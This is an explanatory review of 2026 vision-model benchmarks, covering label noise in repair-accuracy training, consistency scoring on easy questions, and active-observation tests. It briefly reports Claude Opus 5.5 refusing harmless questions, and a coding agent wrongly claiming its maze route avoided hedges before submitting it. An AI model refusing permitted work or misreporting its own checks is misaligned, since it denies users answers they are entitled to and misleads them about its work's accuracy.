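An obvious way to improve a model is to train it on its errors, then test it on similar errors that weren't in its training data. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows how the resulting score, repair accuracy, can give a false impression.

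Researchers generated 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions from the annotations of existing photographs. The two questions in a pair differ in one respect and have opposite answers, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?" A model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 22.2% of the pairs. But when one of the researchers examined 100 of the collected failures, only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 cases the stored label was wrong, and 18 were ambiguous. A search for failures also collects bad labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

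Qi and Wang had three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) answer each question without seeing the label. They kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 12,000 of these pairs, mixed with general material to preserve the model's other abilities.

The model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 82.8% on failures it hadn't trained on. But simple classifiers that read only the questions reached 73.2% after training on the same kind of failures. The failures had similar wording, so a model could answer many of them without the picture. A fairer test used 747 pairs that were chosen regardless of whether the model had failed on them and relabeled by a person. On these pairs, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.4%.

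Repair accuracy also doesn't count the right answers that a model changes to wrong ones. On the fairer test, the trained model fixed 73.8% of the original errors but made 4.9% of the right answers wrong. The net gain was 5 points, far smaller than a jump from 10% to 83% suggests.

The average also hides large differences between types of question. Accuracy on spatial relations rose from 66.7 to 96.8%, even where the wording pointed to the wrong answer, so the model must have used the pictures. On negated questions, the model corrected 88.9% of its earlier errors, but its accuracy on the fairer test fell from 88.7 to 79.7%. Only 6% of the negated questions in training were about absent objects, such as "Is there no mouse?" for the kitchen table, where the correct answer is yes. Accuracy on these questions dropped from 88.0 to 65.9%, because the model had partly learned to give the answer that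 is usually right for objects that are present.

Without the outside judges' filtering, the trained model scored 80.8% on the fairer test, worse than before training, and got only 4.0% of the negations about absent objects right. Standard benchmarks, including the corrected version of POPE, barely reflected this decline. Choosing the model's own failures for training hardly mattered. Training on verified pairs drawn at random gave 92.0%, though the researchers ran this comparison only once.

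The training made the model worse at some tasks it didn't target. When asked which of two images matched a caption, the original model chose correctly for both of two opposite captions in 74.3% of cases, and the trained model did so in 49.6%. Training on the general material alone caused a similar drop, apparently because the model stopped describing the images before choosing. Asking it to describe them first recovered 10.7 points on average.

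On a separate set of photographs showing one object under another, the model answered both yes-or-no questions correctly for 26.4% of the photographs, down from 84.5%. It usually agreed that one object was under the other, but often also agreed that it was on top. When it chose among four captions instead, it picked the right one for all of these photographs.

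## Easy visual questions asked again and again

Qi and Wang passed a model on a pair of opposite questions only if it answered both correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies a stricter rule to questions that most people find easy. It asks four related questions several times each and measures how often a model gets every answer right. One question, for example, is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

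### How the researchers chose 544 questions

Kelly and colleagues built the test in four steps between May and the autumn of 2026:

1. **Write.** They wrote 321 questions, each testing a single skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.
2. **Vary.** They added four variants of each question that needed the same skill. Every variant also had to defeat at least one model, from a panel of seven. This produced 315 complete families of five questions.
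3. **Try on people.** Four people answered each original question without tools. The 251 families where at least three of them were right went on to the next step.
4. **Audit.** The researchers removed another 115 families, mostly because of ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, and cut the rest to four questions each.

The remaining 136 families have 544 questions, 316 with an image and 228 with text only. The variants change the content of the original question. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and the variants use other pictures and ask about third letters, vowels or second consonants.

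People got 90.8% of the 136 original questions in the test right and typically took a minute. That score is somewhat inflated because the same answers were used to choose which questions to keep. People scored 80.3% on the full set of 315 original questions, and nobody tried the variants.

### Right once, at least once and every time

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If $c$ of the six answers are right, its three scores for that question are

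$$\text{one try} = \frac{c}{6}, \qquad \text{at least one of four} = 1-\frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{four of four} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Suppose a model counts the mugs correctly five times and wrongly once. Its score for one try is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. All 15 include at least one right answer, so the score for at least one success in four tries is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 contain only right answers, so the score for four successes in four tries is 33%.

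The main score for a family of four questions is the chance that the model succeeds on all 16 tries, four per question. It multiplies together the chances for each question. If the model gets five out of six tries right on one question and is perfect on the other three, the family scores 33%. If it gets five out of six on all four questions, the family scores 1/81, or about 1%.

| Model | One try (%) | At least one of four (%) | Four of four (%) | All 16 in a family (%) |
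|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The first five rows show the top five of the 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked twelfth. It trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must succeed. It lost some points by refusing to answer harmless questions. Without those refusals, its family score would be about 67%.

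Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since these models succeed at least once in nearly every family. But a model could do that and still fail three of the four questions every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first three columns are almost equal, so it fails about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and gets almost all the others right every time. Asking again wouldn't reveal these errors because the model makes them consistently. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

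Some of these repeated failures could be due to errors in the test. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. The researchers checked this family by hand and found no errors, but a wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern.

There is also no human score to compare with the family score. A person who slipped at random on 9.2% of the questions, the error rate on the originals, would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real slips are probably less random, but 92.4% may well be better than most people would manage. Users might still expect a program to be more consistent than a tired person.

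### Text, images and the causes of error

The top nine models scored between 83 and 97% on text-only families and between 64 and 89% on families with images. The gap was 8.0 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.4 points for Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers selected both the text and image questions for model failures, so this selection alone doesn't explain the gap.

To find the causes, they had Claude Fable 5.2 examine one wrong answer for each of the 1,492 combinations of a model and a question it failed. Claude attributed 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the combinations, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring.

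In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is the same mistake as saying that a five-legged dog has four legs, but here it was much rarer than miscounting.

Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of failed combinations, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Models refused to commit to any answer in only 4% of wrong responses. Nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

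The causes are approximate, partly because the judge was one of the tested models and read only one wrong answer per combination. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%, but it found less hedging (13% instead of 19% overall). Both judges worked from the finished replies, so they couldn't tell whether a model failed to detect a mug or detected it and left it out. The four weakest models also produced about half of all the wrong answers, so the percentages reflect their errors more than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

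### More reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 18 models at a low and a high reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning at the low setting and 6,616 at the high one. Its score on mathematics and rule-following tasks, such as sorting a list, rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The extra reasoning closed 94% of the gap to a perfect score in mathematics and rule-following, but only 9% of the gap in vision.

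More text doesn't add detail to a picture, and extra effort helped GPT-5 little on difficult medical scans. Averaged over the 18 models, extra effort raised the family score by 1.9 points for counting objects and 5.7 for reading text in images, compared with 28.5 for following strict instructions.

Individual models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.9% to 55.7% on vision, so its quick answers must have failed to use some of the visual information it had. Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. With only 51 vision families, each score has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, so small changes mean little.

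### What the selection does to the scores

Because the test includes only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, it can't show how often models fail on the easy questions that people ask in daily life. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they didn't select any question because those models had failed it. But answers from tested models did influence the audit and the choice of which variant to drop. The researchers dropped the variant that was easiest for the models unless the audit had flagged another. The newer models may also share weaknesses with their predecessors.

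The way questions were selected makes progress look larger than it was. One unlucky miss in four tries was enough to include a question, so the panel's models start at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, a panel model, scored 84.5% on a single try, 13.3 points below GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of that difference would have appeared even if the newer model were no better.

According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), Google is still looking for tasks that defeat leading models and is offering $50,000 in prizes for them through a three-week public contest.

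### Tracing ropes and counting loops

GPT-5.5 did far worse on ActiveVision, a July 2026 test that Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its 17 tasks require an observer to keep looking back at the picture. In some, the observer counts scattered things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. In others, the observer follows a tangled rope and lists the labels along it, or finds pieces of fabric that match a template.

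A program draws each picture from random curves and positions, so the right answer is known exactly. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. The test has five pictures per task, or 85 in total.

Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5, the best model, got 9 of 85 right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3 right (3.5%). With so few pictures, the order of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance. Mistakes by the image generator can't explain the gap either, because people's answers nearly always matched the answer key.

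The models failed in different ways on the three kinds of task:

- When counting, they missed a larger share of the objects as the true number grew.
- When following a path, they usually lost it within the first one or two steps. The strict scoring, which rejects a list with a single error, therefore explains little of the failure.
- When comparing two panels, they tended to report no difference. On two of these tasks, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest effort settings.

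Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% but made it nearly a hundred times as expensive. The model also scored 2.4% without the images.

Zhang and colleagues then let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Code with Fable 5 reached 50.6%, Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 37.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. They took 12 to 15 minutes per picture. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can crop and measure, and solved none of the pictures of tangled loops.

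Their programs also made mistakes that the agents didn't notice. In a hedge maze, one program treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing, wrote that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer. Tripathy and Krishnan's small model had the same difficulty judging a box drawn on a photograph, so larger models and better tools haven't solved the verification problem.

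### The best of three tries

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested newer models on 2,876 short-answer questions. Each question had to be clear, have only one answer, depend on the image and be hard to guess from the text alone. Three adults also had to answer it correctly and independently within 60 seconds. The researchers then removed questions that models answered too easily.

Their scoring is the opposite of the family score. A model passes a question if any of three tries is right, which is a form of oracle selection. Even so, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 65.6% of all questions and 27.5% of the counting questions. Its score on a single try can't be higher and is probably lower.

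In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito" (Spanish for "shout") on all three tries, and three other models made the same mistake. In another, a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models said on all three tries that it was looking at the viewer.

Other wrong answers varied when the question was repeated. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 when asked how many rings had the same colour as a marked one. The correct number is 106. A person would have to find almost two matching rings per second to finish within the time limit, so it is hard to see how this question passed a check that was supposed to exclude lengthy counting.

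Su and colleagues don't name the models they used for the final filtering or say how many questions it removed, so the filtering's effect on the scores is unknown. They also report no human check of the program that graded the answers. People could zoom in on the images, while some models received resized images and others the originals, so small differences between models are unreliable.

### Why the results differ so much

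The three tests have few models in common, but two of those models show how much the choice of questions matters.

| Test | Scoring | People (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Average single try | 90.8 | 84.5 | 96.8 |
| ActiveVision | Single try | 96.1 | 10.6 | – |
| *HumanSightBench* | Best of three | – | – | 65.6 |

The scores differ partly because some questions were selected to be hard for models. Kelly and colleagues included a question if a model failed it once, even if models usually got it right, whereas Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered. But ActiveVision has the lowest scores even though its pictures are a sample of what its programs generate and were not selected for known model failures.

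How much looking a question requires seems to matter more. A model can write a short description of four mugs or five coloured letters and answer from that text, but no short description can capture a tangle of rope. Two fifths of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have no picture.

Tests that weren't built around model failures give results in between. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models on 55 existing benchmarks, favouring difficult ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting, below the 94.0% for people but far above its own 27.5% on *HumanSightBench*. It matched people at reading text (98.1% against 98.0%) and at judging positions in flat images (96.0% against 95.8%), but was well behind them at visual recognition (77.0% against 98.9%). The benchmarks include Vo and colleagues' altered animals and logos, but the main results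 combine them with other tests.

Rasheed and colleagues also found that tools improved counting when the model marked each object and then counted the marks. In their tests, tools raised the cost by 4 to 20%, while more reasoning could cost several times as much, up to 13 times, and sometimes brought only a small gain.

ActiveVision scores do not seem to be public for GPT-6 Astra or later models. The closest substitute is *SpaceAct* (October 2026), in which a model moves through a three-dimensional scene and can change what it looks at. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 65.0 and Gemini 4 Argon 42.1, and the median of the ten models was 23.1. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had both beaten Claude Opus 5.5 by more than 13 points on the family score, so consistency on easy questions about still images is a poor guide to how well a model can explore a scene.
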